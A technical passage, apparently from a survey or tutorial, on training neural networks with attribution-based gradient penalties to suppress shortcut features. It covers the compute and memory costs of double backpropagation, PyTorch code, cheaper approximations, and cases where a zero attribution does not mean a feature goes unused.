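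Baek and colleagues tried this on simulated data with 100 features. Five were relevant, and three of those were on the list. The penalty reduced the mean squared error from 1.05 to 0.56. The average importance of the listed features, measured with integrated gradients, rose from 1.7 to 5.9, and that of the irrelevant features fell from 0.92 to 0.76. One of the two relevant features missing from the list interacted with a listed feature, and its importance more than doubled. Training did not use integrated gradients, so the penalty did not change these scores by optimizing them directly.

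On survival data for ten cancers, the average concordance index, a measure related to AUC, rose from 0.656 to 0.668 for one of the three models tested. Giving that model only the listed genes lowered the index to 0.642. For this kind of problem, an incomplete gene list seems to work better for guiding the model than for restricting its inputs.

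## What the second derivative costs in compute and memory

All these penalties require double backpropagation, whether they act on gradients at the training examples or at points interpolated between them. The extra compute and memory this takes limit how many references a developer can use, and were also the main argument for a rival method, contextual decomposition.

### One training step, pass by pass

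With a squared-gradient penalty on marked pixels, a training step has four parts:

1. Run the network on the batch and keep every layer's activations, the numbers that the layer outputs.
2. Run a first backward pass from the chosen output to the pixels. The result is the input gradient. The software records each operation of this pass, just as it recorded the forward pass.
3. Compute the penalty from the gradient, multiply it by λ and add it to the task loss.
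4. Run a second backward pass from this sum to the weights. It goes through the recorded backward pass first and then through the forward pass.

Etmann describes the recorded computation as a network twice as deep as the original, with the forward pass as its first half and the first backward pass as its second half. The second backward pass is then ordinary backpropagation through this longer network. Each weight matrix appears once in each half, so its gradient is the sum of two terms.

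Fel and colleagues give short PyTorch code for a penalty on a direction inside the network. Adapted to marked pixels, it looks like this:

```python
x.requires_grad_(True)
logits = model(x)                                      # forward pass
score = logits.gather(1, y[:, None]).sum()             # correct-class logits
g, = torch.autograd.grad(score, x, create_graph=True)  # first backward pass
penalty = ((mask * g) ** 2).sum() / len(x)
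loss = F.cross_entropy(logits, y) + lam * penalty
loss.backward()                                        # second backward pass
```

The option `create_graph=True` makes PyTorch record the first backward pass. Without it, `g` is an array of numbers with no link to the weights. PyTorch also frees the record of the forward pass once it has computed `g`, so the last line stops with an error. Setting `retain_graph=True` instead avoids the error, and the loss includes the penalty, but the penalty has no effect on training.

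The third line sums the scores of the whole batch so that one backward pass gives the gradients for all the images. This works if each image's score depends only on its own pixels. Batch normalisation breaks this condition during training, because it rescales each image's activations using statistics of the whole batch.

### Why no Hessian is ever formed

A Hessian is a table of second derivatives. Training with the penalty involves second derivatives because the weight updates depend on how each entry of the input gradient changes with each weight. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and VGG-16, which has about 138 million weights, the full table would have about 20 trillion entries. But training only requires the product of this table and one vector, which backpropagation can compute without building the table.

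Fel and colleagues show how this works in a ReLU network. Let the score be s = w·z_L, where each layer computes zₖ = ReLU(Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ) from the layer below and z₀ is the input. ReLU either passes a unit's value on or blocks it, so one can write it as a gate Dₖ, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each open unit and a 0 for each closed one. The derivative of the score in a direction v is then a product:

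a = w · D_L W_L ⋯ D₁W₁ v

Reading the product from the right gives a forward pass for the direction v. It starts with u₀ = v and continues with uₖ = DₖWₖuₖ₋₁, with the gates fixed and no biases. Reading it from the left gives the usual backward signal, which starts with e_L = w and continues with eₖ₋₁ = WₖᵀDₖeₖ. Half the squared derivative, ½a², has this gradient with respect to Wₖ:

a · (Dₖeₖ) uₖ₋₁ᵀ

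The ordinary gradient of the score is (Dₖeₖ) zₖ₋₁ᵀ. The penalty's gradient differs only in that it includes the factor a and propagates the direction v forward through the network instead of the input. For a penalty on the whole input gradient, v is that gradient and the factor a is dropped.

As a small example, a network has two inputs, the lesion and the patch, and two hidden units without biases. Both inputs equal 1, and the patch direction is v = (0, 1). The first unit has weights (1, 2) and the second has (1, −3), so their sums are 3 and −2, and only the first gate is open. With output weights w = (2, 1), the derivative along the patch is a = 2 · 2 = 4. The backward signal after the gates is (2, 0), so the gradient of the penalty ½a² for the first unit's patch weight is 4 · 2 · 1 = 8, and the gradients for the other hidden weights are 0. Differentiating ½(w₁W₁₂)² by hand gives the same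 result, w₁²W₁₂ = 8.

The penalty does not correct the second unit's patch weight of −3, because the unit's gate is closed on this image. The unit would still respond to the patch on an image that opens the gate. The penalty therefore depends on having training images that open the relevant gates.

The biases get no correction on any image either. They affect the gradient only by opening and closing gates, and a gate's derivative is zero except at the switching point, where it is undefined. Etmann points out that the penalty therefore jumps whenever a gate switches, which might make training unstable. He found in a small example that averaging over a batch smooths the jumps, so he doesn't consider them a serious problem in practice.

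### An estimate of the compute

The estimates below are in units of one forward pass on a batch and count only the large multiplications by weights. Each layer needs one such multiplication in the forward pass. Ordinary backpropagation needs two more of about the same size, one to pass the gradient to the layer below and one to compute the gradient for the layer's own weights. An ordinary training step therefore takes about three units.

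Take the compute for one forward pass as one unit. With a gradient penalty, the first backward pass also takes one unit, because it computes gradients only for the pixels. The second backward pass goes back through both of these passes at two units each, which adds four. The total is about six units, compared with three for an ordinary training step.

Etmann counts the operations exactly but leaves out those that compute weight gradients. For a network with L layers, he gets 2L − 1 for ordinary training, 4L − 1 with the Drucker–Le Cun penalty on the loss gradient, and 5L − 2 with penalties on other outputs. With 16 layers, the counts are 31, 63 and 78, so training with the penalties takes 2.0 and 2.5 times as many operations as ordinary training. The 5L − 2 count includes a separate backward pass for the task loss. In the code above, PyTorch adds the gradients from the task loss and the penalty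 before propagating them back through the layers together, which should reduce the total to about twice that of ordinary training.

Expected gradients evaluates the network at blended inputs, so it can't reuse the forward pass of the task loss. Each draw therefore adds six units, and a step with k references takes about 3 + 6k units. For k = 1 this is nine units, three times an ordinary step. The additional gradient call takes two of the six extra units and differentiating through it takes the other four, although Erion and colleagues describe k = 1 as needing only one additional gradient call per step.

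The leukaemia experiment used k = 10, at which a training step with the attribution prior takes 21 times as much compute as an ordinary step. Its five extra epochs with the graph prior would then have taken nearly as much compute as the 120 ordinary epochs before them.

Integrated gradients follows the same formula, with the number of points on the line in place of k. With the recommended 20 to 300 points, a step would take between 41 and 601 times as much compute as an ordinary one.

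A penalty on the full Jacobian requires a separate gradient for each of the C classes, so its computation grows by a factor of C. For ReLU networks, Etmann found a way to reduce this by adding up the signals from all the classes and sending them once through the part of the second backward pass that goes through the original forward pass. This works because that part is linear in the signals it carries. The method saves almost a third of the operations when there are many classes, and uses about as much memory as a single gradient penalty. With 16 layers and 1,000 classes, it reduces the operations from about 47,000 to 32,000, which is still about a thousand times as many as ordinary training requires.

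When the penalty concerns only one direction v, Fel and colleagues suggest forward-mode differentiation as an alternative. It computes the derivative along v together with the output, so only one backward pass is needed. By the same estimate, this saves no arithmetic. The forward pass now carries two quantities and takes two units, and the backward pass through both takes four, for the same total of six. The advantage is that the software never has to differentiate a backward pass.

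### An estimate of the memory

An ordinary training step keeps each layer's activations in memory until the backward pass reaches that layer. If these activations take one unit of memory, a gradient penalty needs about two units, because it also keeps the intermediate gradients from the first backward pass. Expected gradients with k draws needs 1 + 2k units, one for the task loss and two for each draw. The weights and optimiser state take the same amount of memory in every case.

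With expected gradients, a developer can lower peak memory by backpropagating the task loss first and freeing its activations before computing the penalty. PyTorch adds the penalty's weight gradients to those already stored, so the update is the same as when the two losses are backpropagated together. For k = 1, this lowers the peak from three units to two without extra computation. A gradient penalty doesn't benefit because it shares its forward pass with the task loss, and separating the two would require running that pass again.

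With several references, most penalties depend on the average of all k draws, so the recorded draws must be held in memory together, which takes 2k units. An alternative is to compute the average without recording, then repeat the same draws one at a time with recording, weighting each by the derivative of the penalty with respect to the average. This keeps peak memory at two units for any k but raises compute from 3 + 6k to 3 + 8k.

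Checkpointing also saves memory, by keeping the activations of only a few layers and recomputing the others when the backward pass needs them. For an ordinary step, this adds about one forward pass, so compute rises from three units to four. For a gradient penalty, the program has to recompute both the forward pass and the recorded backward pass, so compute rises from six units to at least eight.

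### Measured costs

Rieger and colleagues timed the methods on DecoyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which a grey patch in a random corner gives away the class. They used a small convolutional network, batches of 64 and one Titan X graphics card.

| Training method | Seconds per epoch | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.7 | 0.027 |
| Squared-gradient penalty | 11.2 | 0.046 |
| Expected gradients | 17.8 | 0.046 |
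| Contextual decomposition | 17.1 | 0.068 |

Training with the gradient penalty took 2.4 times as long as ordinary training, compared with an estimate of 2. Expected gradients took 3.8 times as long, compared with an estimate of 3 for k = 1. Both methods needed 1.7 times the memory of ordinary training. Rieger and colleagues recorded memory for only the larger of the two passes that each method runs, and the estimate for separate passes is also the same for both methods, at two units. The measured ratio is probably below two because the weights take up part of the memory.

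Results for several gradients per example are further from the estimates. Liu and Avci trained their comment classifier in 1 minute without a penalty, 6 minutes with integrated gradients at 10 points, and 30 minutes at 50 points. The estimates for the two penalised runs would be 21 and 101 minutes. Training was faster than that partly because they didn't send the penalty's gradient to the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word. They left this out in part because those second derivatives were slow to compute. The classifier also had only one convolutional layer, so much of the original minute may have been spent on work that the penalty doesn't repeat. The penalised models reached their best performance in later epochs, so these times understate the extra compute they needed.

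*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) repeated the sparsity experiment on the NHANES health survey. Training with 32 references took about 130 times as long as training with an attribution that needs one gradient per example, much more than the estimated 33 times. Fixed overheads may explain the difference, because small networks like this one do little arithmetic per operation. More references also improved the predictions in this experiment, so k = 1 isn't always the best choice.

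The pass counts seem to predict the cost to within a factor of two for one gradient per example. For many gradients per example, the measured cost ranged from a third of the estimate to four times the estimate, depending on the network and the code.

### The dispute over the skin-lesion data

Rieger and colleagues proposed contextual decomposition as an alternative to gradients that uses fewer computing resources. The method splits each layer's output into a part from a chosen group of features, such as the pixels of a patch, and a part from everything else. It carries both parts forward to the logits, and the penalty applies to the chosen group's part, so training needs only an ordinary backward pass.

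Critics have raised three objections to gradient penalties. The first is that differentiating a gradient takes a lot of computation and is often intractable. The second is that a gradient penalty can't take full advantage of frozen layers, which keep their pretrained weights while only the last layers train. The third is that even the simplest gradient method more than doubles memory use.

For the skin-lesion photographs, they froze the early layers of a VGG-16 network and trained only its fully connected layers. With the squared-gradient penalty, they had to limit batches to 16 images to fit the graphics card, and higher learning rates made the loss overflow. Their accuracy results for the penalty therefore come from trying only a few settings. They left out expected gradients, citing its slow training and large memory needs.

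Erion and colleagues answered in their supplement by comparing expected gradients, the squared-gradient penalty and contextual decomposition. They used Rieger and colleagues' code and data and trained the whole VGG-16 network with each method. They used batches of four images, the most that contextual decomposition could fit on an RTX 2080 Ti card, although both gradient methods could fit more. All three methods were slower than ordinary training. Expected gradients and the squared-gradient penalty were about equally fast and used about the same amount of memory. Contextual decomposition was slower than both and used more memory.

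Erion and colleagues traced the difference to the frozen layers. Rieger's group had computed the image features and the decompositions up to the last frozen layer in advance, so it did not have to run those layers during training. Erion and colleagues also suspected that Rieger's group had used too many references for expected gradients.

In the frozen layers, the decomposition of a given image and patch never changes, so a program can store it. A gradient penalty can't use this shortcut, because the input gradient is computed backward from the output and changes with every update to the last layers. Each step has to propagate the gradient down through the frozen layers to the pixels, then propagate the penalty's derivative back up. By the estimate above, this takes two units per step in those layers, plus a third for the forward pass unless the activations are stored. Expected gradients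 always needs the third unit, because its blends are new at every step.

So the second objection holds, and it applies to the experiment that Rieger and colleagues ran. The other two don't hold up well. Double backpropagation takes a fixed multiple of the compute used in ordinary training, and on DecoyMNIST contextual decomposition was slower than the gradient penalty and used the most memory of all. Erion and colleagues go too far when they blame the reported differences on errors in the re-implementation, since they attribute the speed mainly to precomputation in their own supplement, and precomputation is a legitimate way to train.

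The compute required also depends on how many features need attributions. Contextual decomposition gives one number for a whole group of features, which is enough for a prior about a single patch. A smoothness prior needs a separate attribution for every pixel, so contextual decomposition would take about 50,000 additional forward passes per step for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Expected gradients gets all of these attributions from one backward pass. Erion and colleagues accept that contextual decomposition will probably be faster if a developer needs only a few groups, trains only part of the network and uses an architecture that the method supports.

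### Fused attention and compilers

Erion and colleagues cited as an advantage that expected gradients works automatically with any network that TensorFlow or PyTorch can differentiate, whereas contextual decomposition needs special rules for each type of layer. That advantage is smaller now because software written to speed up transformers, the networks behind language models, often supports only first derivatives.

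The attention layers in transformers compare every position in a text or image with every other. The simple implementation stores a table of all these comparisons. A fused kernel avoids storing the table by doing the whole calculation in a single program on the graphics card. According to PyTorch's tutorial, fused attention can be much faster than the simple version. But fused kernels have handwritten backward passes, and double backpropagation also needs the derivative of the backward pass.

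In the forum thread *2nd derivative for attn is not working*, a user reports that a transformer trained on its own derivatives worked in PyTorch 1.13.0 but failed in 2.1.0, with an error that the derivative of the memory-efficient attention kernel's backward pass was not implemented. In another thread, *RuntimeError*, a user reports the same problem with FlashAttention, a widely used fused kernel, in a GPT model.

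The usual remedy is to return to the simple version of attention, which developers can select in PyTorch with the "math" option of `sdpa_kernel`. This version consists of ordinary operations that the software can differentiate twice, but it uses more memory because it stores the full table of attention scores. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the table has about 17 million entries per attention head. With 32 heads and two bytes per entry, it takes up about a gigabyte per layer for each text, before counting what the recorded backward pass adds.

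Fused kernels can support second derivatives. Morehead's *jvp flash attention* provides one as a separate package for PyTorch 2.8 and later, though it is still labelled beta. Penalizing an internal layer also reduces the problem, because only the attention layers above it need second derivatives.

Compilers cause a similar difficulty. Second derivatives work in PyTorch's default mode, which runs operations one at a time. `torch.compile` speeds up training by analysing the network in advance. According to a PyTorch developer forum post, *How does torch.compile work with autograd?*, it traces the forward and backward computations as one graph and then splits it in two. PyTorch's *torch.compile has different autograd semantics* (last updated December 2025) adds that the compiler fixes the backward half at that point. The page explains how to handle mixed precision but doesn't mention second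 derivatives.

Trying to differentiate the compiled backward pass produces an error that the compiler "does not currently support double backward", as the thread *Torch.compile emits double backward error even when the corresponding function is disabled* shows. PyTorch's developers added this error because the compiler had previously returned wrong results without warning.

A developer can leave the network uncompiled and accept slower training, or compute the first derivative inside the compiled function with PyTorch's `torch.func` tools. A user in the thread *`compile` a function with `autograd`* reports that the second approach seemed to work in a small test where the usual `torch.autograd` call had failed. This is probably because the compiler then treats the first derivative as part of the forward computation and has to differentiate only once.

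## Ways to make the penalties cheaper

Double backpropagation roughly doubles the compute and memory of a training step, and much of the software that speeds up transformers does not support it. A substitute can help by reducing the arithmetic or by needing only first derivatives. Several well-known substitutes need only first derivatives without reducing the arithmetic. The compute figures below are in units of one forward pass. An ordinary training step takes three units, and a step with an exact squared-gradient penalty takes six.

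### Forward-mode differentiation

For a penalty on a single direction, forward-mode differentiation also takes six units, but an ordinary backward pass can follow it.

The same trick works for the whole input gradient g, even though g has an entry for every pixel. The weight update needs the derivative of the squared gradient with respect to the weights:

∂/∂θ Σᵢ gᵢ² = 2 · Σᵢ gᵢ · ∂gᵢ/∂θ

The right-hand side is also the derivative of 2·Σᵢ vᵢgᵢ if v is a fixed copy of g. A program can therefore compute g with a plain backward pass, store it as v, and use forward mode to compute Σᵢ vᵢgᵢ, the derivative of the output along v. In a linear model with weights (3, 4), the penalty is 25 and its derivative is (6, 8). With v fixed at (3, 4), the expression 2·(3w₁ + 4w₂) has the same derivative, but its value is 50, so the program must compute the penalty's value separately.

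*AgentGarten* (2026) applies this to a video generator. The generator trains against a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real videos from generated ones, and squared-gradient penalties keep the discriminator's training stable. Most of the discriminator is a frozen backbone, and only a small head learns. The program runs the backbone forwards, then backwards to get g, then forwards again with forward-mode differentiation along g. An ordinary backward pass then updates the head. This gives the penalty's exact derivative without differentiating a fused kernel's backward pass.

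This saves no arithmetic, because the frozen layers need three passes, just as they do with double backpropagation. If every layer were trainable, the total would be about eight units instead of six. The method also needs attention kernels that support forward-mode differentiation.

### Finite differences

Finlay and Oberman replaced the second derivative with a difference between two losses:

Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ)² ≈ ( (L(x + h·d) − L(x)) / h )²

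Here d is the input gradient rescaled to length one, and h is a small step, 0.01 in their experiments. One backward pass computes d, and a second differentiates the right-hand side with respect to the weights. The program treats d as a constant in the second pass, which is harmless when h is small, for the same reason that v could stay fixed above. For a penalty on marked pixels, a developer can set the other entries of the gradient to zero before rescaling it.

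Finite differences take about seven units, one more than double backpropagation, because the program runs the network forwards at two points and propagates back through both runs. Yet Finlay and Oberman found them faster than double backpropagation, by roughly 10% on MNIST networks and 50% on CIFAR-10 networks. The gain must come from the software, which probably handles ordinary backward passes more efficiently than recorded ones. Training on CIFAR-10 took about 5.2 hours with the penalty and 2.1 hours without it, a ratio of 2.5. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with four consumer graphics cards took about 33 hours with the penalty and 20 hours without it.

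The approximation is inaccurate where the slope changes within the step. Suppose the loss rises with slope 1 for the first half of a step of 0.01 and with slope 21 for the second half. The exact penalty is 1, but the finite difference is 0.11/0.01 = 11, so the approximate penalty is 121. Finlay and Oberman count this as an advantage, because an attacker looks for a steep rise just beyond the training image. It may also help with ReLU networks, because a finite difference can detect a gate that opens within the step, while an exact penalty gives no signal about a closed gate.

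A cruder version moves the input in a random direction, so it doesn't need the gradient. In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) could not use the exact penalty on their 8-billion-parameter discriminator because FlashAttention, gradient checkpointing and PyTorch's tool for splitting a model across graphics cards did not support double backpropagation. Instead they penalised the squared difference between the discriminator's outputs for a real sample and for the same sample with added Gaussian noise, and training collapsed without this term.

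For small noise with standard deviation σ, the squared difference between the model's outputs on the clean and noisy inputs averages σ² times the squared gradient, which is Bishop's equivalence again. A training step takes six units of compute. The estimate is noisy because the standard deviation of a single draw is about 1.4 times its mean, regardless of the number of pixels.

The length of the step is a greater concern. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph moves it a total distance of about 39, whereas Finlay and Oberman's step is 0.01. Over the longer distance, the difference may be a poor estimate of the gradient at the photograph itself. This hardly matters if the aim is a stable discriminator, but a developer who wants to remove a shortcut would have to restrict the noise to the marked pixels, which is close to training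 on ordinary augmented data.

Other video generators use similar penalties. *Phased One-Step Adversarial Equilibrium for Video Diffusion Models* (2025) compares original and perturbed points to avoid second derivatives, and *VDOT++* (2026) uses Lin and colleagues' formula divided by σ².

### Random projections of the Jacobian

A penalty on the full Jacobian J, which has one row for each of the C classes, needs a separate gradient for every class. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* instead uses the gradient of one random weighted sum of the logits fₖ. The method draws a unit vector v uniformly from all directions in C dimensions, computes the input gradient of Σₖ vₖfₖ, and multiplies its squared length by C.

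The result is correct on average. The squared length of the mixed gradient is

Σₖ Σₗ vₖ · vₗ · (JJᵀ)ₖₗ

where (JJᵀ)ₖₗ is the product of the gradients for classes k and l, summed over pixels. Flipping the sign of vₖ leaves the distribution of v unchanged, so vₖ·vₗ averages to zero whenever k and l differ. The squares vₖ² all have the same average and add up to 1, so each averages 1/C. Only the diagonal terms remain, and their sum is the squared norm of J divided by C. Multiplying by C gives the exact penalty. Developers should take this factor from the paper's algorithm, because one of its displayed formulas leaves it out, and with 1,000 classes the penalty would be 1,000 times too weak.

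In the two-class skin-lesion example, the "benign" logit has a derivative of 3 along the patch and the "malignant" logit has a derivative of 0, so the exact penalty is 9. A random v = (cos t, sin t) gives an estimate of 18·cos² t, which ranges from 0 to 18 and averages 9.

The paper proves that the variance of one draw is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) times the square of the true value, where C is the number of classes, so the factor is always below 2. With 10 classes and a batch of 100 images, the relative error of the batch average is at most about 12% if the draws are independent. Because the estimate of the penalty itself is unbiased, these errors average out over many steps, unlike those of squared expected gradients.

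On MNIST, one projection, three projections and the exact penalty gave nearly identical accuracy and Jacobian norms. With one projection, training took 1.3 times as long as ordinary training for a small network and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Varga and colleagues had also found no loss of accuracy from a single projection. On ImageNet, where the exact penalty would need 1,000 gradients per image, a ResNet-18 trained with projections became more robust to adversarial attacks but not visibly more robust to random noise. The ImageNet results come from a single run per penalty strength.

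The random vector can also be in the input space. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* draws a Gaussian vector u with one entry per input feature and uses forward mode to compute Ju, the change in the logits along u, in one forward pass. The squared length of Ju, averaged over draws of u, again equals the exact penalty. Setting the entries of u outside a mask to zero would restrict the penalty to the marked features.

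Projections work only for sums of squares. They can't replace the smoothness or sparsity priors, which need a separate attribution for every feature.

### Networks without biases

Expected gradients with k references takes 3 + 6k units per step. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* avoids the factor k by changing the network so that one gradient gives the exact value of integrated gradients.

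The change is to remove the bias, the constant that each layer adds to its weighted sums. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies every layer's output by α, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). Average pooling and max pooling keep this property. The whole network then satisfies

f(αx) = α · f(x) for all α > 0

and is called homogeneous of degree one. Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives

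α · ∂f/∂xᵢ (at αx) = α · ∂f/∂xᵢ (at x)

Dividing by α shows that the gradient is the same everywhere on the line from zero to x. Integrated gradients from a zero reference averages the gradient along this line and multiplies by xᵢ, so

IGᵢ(x, 0) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ (at x)

For example, let f = 2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂). At (1, 1), the output is 6 and the gradient is (2, 4). The attributions are 2 and 4, which add up to the output, as completeness requires. The saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) can't arise in a network without biases, because both of its ones are biases.

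Removing the biases cost little accuracy on ImageNet:

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Without biases | Gap to integrated gradients with biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.2% | 78.5% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.4% | 90.3% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.6% | 91.1% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The gap is the average relative difference between input times gradient and a numerical estimate of integrated gradients. The two agree almost perfectly in networks without biases but differ greatly in networks with them. For the bias-free ResNet-50 variant, though, the error rate rose by about a fifth, from 7.4% to 8.9%.

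The paper then repeated Erion and colleagues' sparsity experiment on the NHANES health survey. The bias-free network with input times gradient had a higher average AUC than every other method that uses one gradient per example, including expected gradients with one reference. Expected gradients needed about 32 references to match it and did slightly better with more. Removing the biases without adding a penalty hardly changed the AUC, so the improvement came from the attributions.

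The 130-fold difference in training time comes from a separate measurement on a ResNet-50 with batches of two ImageNet photographs. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* reports 1.12 seconds and 14.6 gigabytes per step for expected gradients with 32 references, compared with 0.0086 seconds and 4.2 gigabytes for the bias-free method.

The main drawback is that users can't choose the reference. It is always zero, which for normalised photographs is the average colour, so a patch close to that colour gets almost no attribution. The method also excludes most current architectures, because neither GELU, the usual smooth activation function in transformers, nor softmax attention is homogeneous.

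### Penalising less often

Another option is to apply an exact penalty on every nth step and multiply λ by n to keep its average strength. The average compute per step falls from 6 units to 3 + 3/n, so with n = 10 training takes about 10% more compute than without a penalty. Peak memory stays the same because each penalised step uses as much memory as before.

*VDOT++* goes further and applies the whole adversarial loss for the discriminator only on every tenth critic step, starting after 900 warm-up steps. But this schedule is part of a training recipe with several other losses, so it isn't evidence that a penalty for a shortcut would still work if applied the same way.

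Applying the penalty on fewer steps with a larger λ can make training unstable. Suppose plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 minimises λ·w², where w is the weight on a shortcut. With λ = 10 on every step, each penalised step multiplies w by 0.8. With λ = 100 on every tenth step, each penalised step multiplies it by −1, so the weight changes sign without shrinking. The task loss can also restore the shortcut during the nine steps between penalties.

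A developer can instead train normally and add the penalty in a final phase. Erion and colleagues did this with the graph prior and, on ImageNet, with the smoothness prior. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from a pretrained network, which cut their training from 300 epochs to 100. On eight V100 graphics cards, that shortened training from about three weeks to one.

The drawback is that the network has already learnt to use the shortcut, so its gradients are large when the penalty begins. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the gradient norm changes drastically at the start. Accuracy collapsed unless they used an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and began with a learning rate of 0.00001.

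### Penalising a late layer

If the penalty acts on the derivative of the output with respect to a hidden layer instead of the pixels, only the layers above it need double backpropagation. When those layers account for a share q of the compute, a step takes 3 + 3q units. In a network with twelve equal blocks and a penalty after the ninth, q is ¼ and a step takes 3.75 units. A penalty at the last layer adds almost no compute.

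This also removes the objection about frozen layers raised in the dispute over the skin-lesion data. If the penalty starts above the frozen layers, its gradients don't have to be computed through them, so a program can compute the layers' outputs once and store them.

At a hidden layer, the developer needs to know which direction in the activations represents the patch, because a mask over pixels can't be used there directly. Fel and colleagues estimated this direction from the average difference between activations for images with and without the unwanted feature. If the lower layers are trainable, training can move the information to another direction, so they recomputed it every 100 steps. They used only 128 images for this, which adds little computation.

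### Vision transformers on ImageNet

The most informative large-scale comparison used none of these approximations. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained their Swin Transformer with exact double backpropagation and measured the time per batch on eight V100 cards:

| Training | Seconds per batch | Accuracy under attack, 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.75 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
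| Gradient penalty | 1.85 | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial, three attack steps | 2.94 | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

Training with the penalty took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, somewhat more than the estimated factor of two, and 63% as long as adversarial training. The penalty and adversarial training are nearly equally effective against weak attacks. However, the adversarially trained network had been trained for attacks of 4/255, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that one trained for weaker attacks might have done better against them. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 increased accuracy under the strongest attack to 52.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 77.8% to about 76.2%.

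They also trained the network to align the gradient of a class logit with the edges in the image instead of shrinking it, which is closer to an attribution prior in the usual sense. Accuracy was 76.8% on unaltered images and 35.0% under attacks of 4/255. So training a transformer to have large gradients in particular places can change how it responds to altered pixels, even with no limit on the size of the gradients. Similar penalties on loss gradients did not give good results.

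A network could pass these tests and still rely on a large coloured patch, because an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 4/255 can't add or remove one.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) studies how the training procedure itself, without an explicit penalty, can make attributions more stable against small input changes. It finds that large learning rates make attributions more localised but training less stable. This approach can't include a mask, so it can't target a particular feature.

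### Costs compared

The table lists the compute and memory needed beyond an ordinary training step. Compute is measured in forward passes, and memory in full sets of stored activations. The estimates are for networks with all layers trainable unless otherwise noted.

| Method | Extra passes | Extra memory | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact squared-gradient penalty | 3 | 1 | Nothing |
| Expected gradients, k references | 6k | 2k | Precision when k is small |
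| Forward mode, one direction | 3 | 1 | All other directions |
| Forward mode, whole gradient | 5, or 2 with a frozen backbone and small head | 1 | Nothing, but needs forward-mode kernels |
| Finite difference along the gradient | 4 | 1 | Accuracy where the slope changes within the step |
| Finite difference along random noise | 3 | 1 | Precision, and a clear link to the local gradient |
| Random projection of the Jacobian | 3, instead of 3 or more per class | 1 | Precision in each step |
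| Network without biases | 3 | 1 | Choice of reference, smooth activations, some accuracy |
| Penalty on every nth step | 3/n on average | 1 at the peak | Control between penalised steps |
| Penalty for a share p of training | 3p on average | 1 in that phase | Control while the network first learns |
| Penalty on a late layer, with a share q of the compute above it | 3q | about q | Direct use of pixel masks |

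## When a small attribution means that a feature is not used

A network trained with any of these penalties may still use the marked feature, even if the penalty is exactly zero on every training example. A developer therefore can't rule out such use by checking that the penalty is close to zero after training.

### Flat at the data, steep in between

Let t stand for the patch in a skin-lesion photograph, with t = 0 for no patch and t = 1 for a full one. Suppose the network's output depends on it as

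f(t) = 3t² − 2t³

Suppose a network's output is 3t² − 2t³, where t is 0 for photographs without the patch and 1 for photographs with it. The derivative, 6t(1 − t), is 0 at both values and reaches 1.5 halfway between them, where there are no photographs. A squared-gradient penalty at the data points is therefore zero, even though adding the patch changes the output from 0 to 1. A ReLU network can do the same with only two hidden units by computing 2·ReLU(t − ¼) − 2·ReLU(t − ¾), which is flat near 0 and 1 and rises in between.

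On the skin-lesion data, the penalty acts only at t = 1, because only the patched photographs have masks, so a function that is flat there has a small penalty even if it rises steeply elsewhere. Sarpong and Commey illustrate saturation with a function that rises by 0.993 between t = 0 and t = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at t = 1. Its squared gradient there is almost 900 times smaller than that of f(t) = t, although the two functions rely on the patch about equally.

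Expected gradients, by contrast, gives the patch an attribution of 1 when a patched photograph and its reference differ only in the patch. This is the average of 6α(1 − α) over the line between them, and completeness guarantees it because only one feature has changed. A penalty with one draw per example also works, since the square of a single draw averages 1.2.

### When the credit goes to another feature

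Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. It says little about local behaviour, as the impossibility theorems showed, and it doesn't settle which of several features gets the credit. Let c be the evidence in the lesion, 0 for malignant and 1 for benign, let p be the patch, and let the output be

f(c, p) = c + (1 − c)·(p − c)²

| Photograph | c | p | Output | Derivative along the patch |
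|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign, no patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Benign, patch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Malignant, patch (absent from the data) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

This model classifies every kind of photograph in the dataset correctly. Its derivative along the patch, 2(1 − c)(p − c), is zero wherever c = 1 or p = c, which includes every point on the lines between patched and unpatched training photographs. Every draw of expected gradients therefore gives the patch an attribution of 0. Yet the model classifies a malignant lesion with a patch as benign, the mistake the penalty was supposed to prevent.

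SHAP values have a similar problem. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function of two features for data that lie on a ring. The SHAP value of the first feature is 0 at every point of the ring, although the function depends on that feature there. Computing SHAP values requires evaluating the function outside the ring, and the function's values there were chosen so that the contributions cancel.

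They also proved that if a feature's SHAP value is 0 for every combination of feature values that each occur in the data, even if never together, the function doesn't depend on the feature anywhere among those combinations. For tabular data, a developer can generate such combinations by shuffling each column independently. The theorem is about SHAP, but shuffling also helps expected gradients in the example above. It produces malignant lesions with a patch, and expected gradients gives the patch an attribution of 1 when the reference is a malignant lesion without one. Shuffling the pixels of photographs independently would produce only noise, so for images a developer has to edit the whole patch into the image.

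### Where the inference is valid

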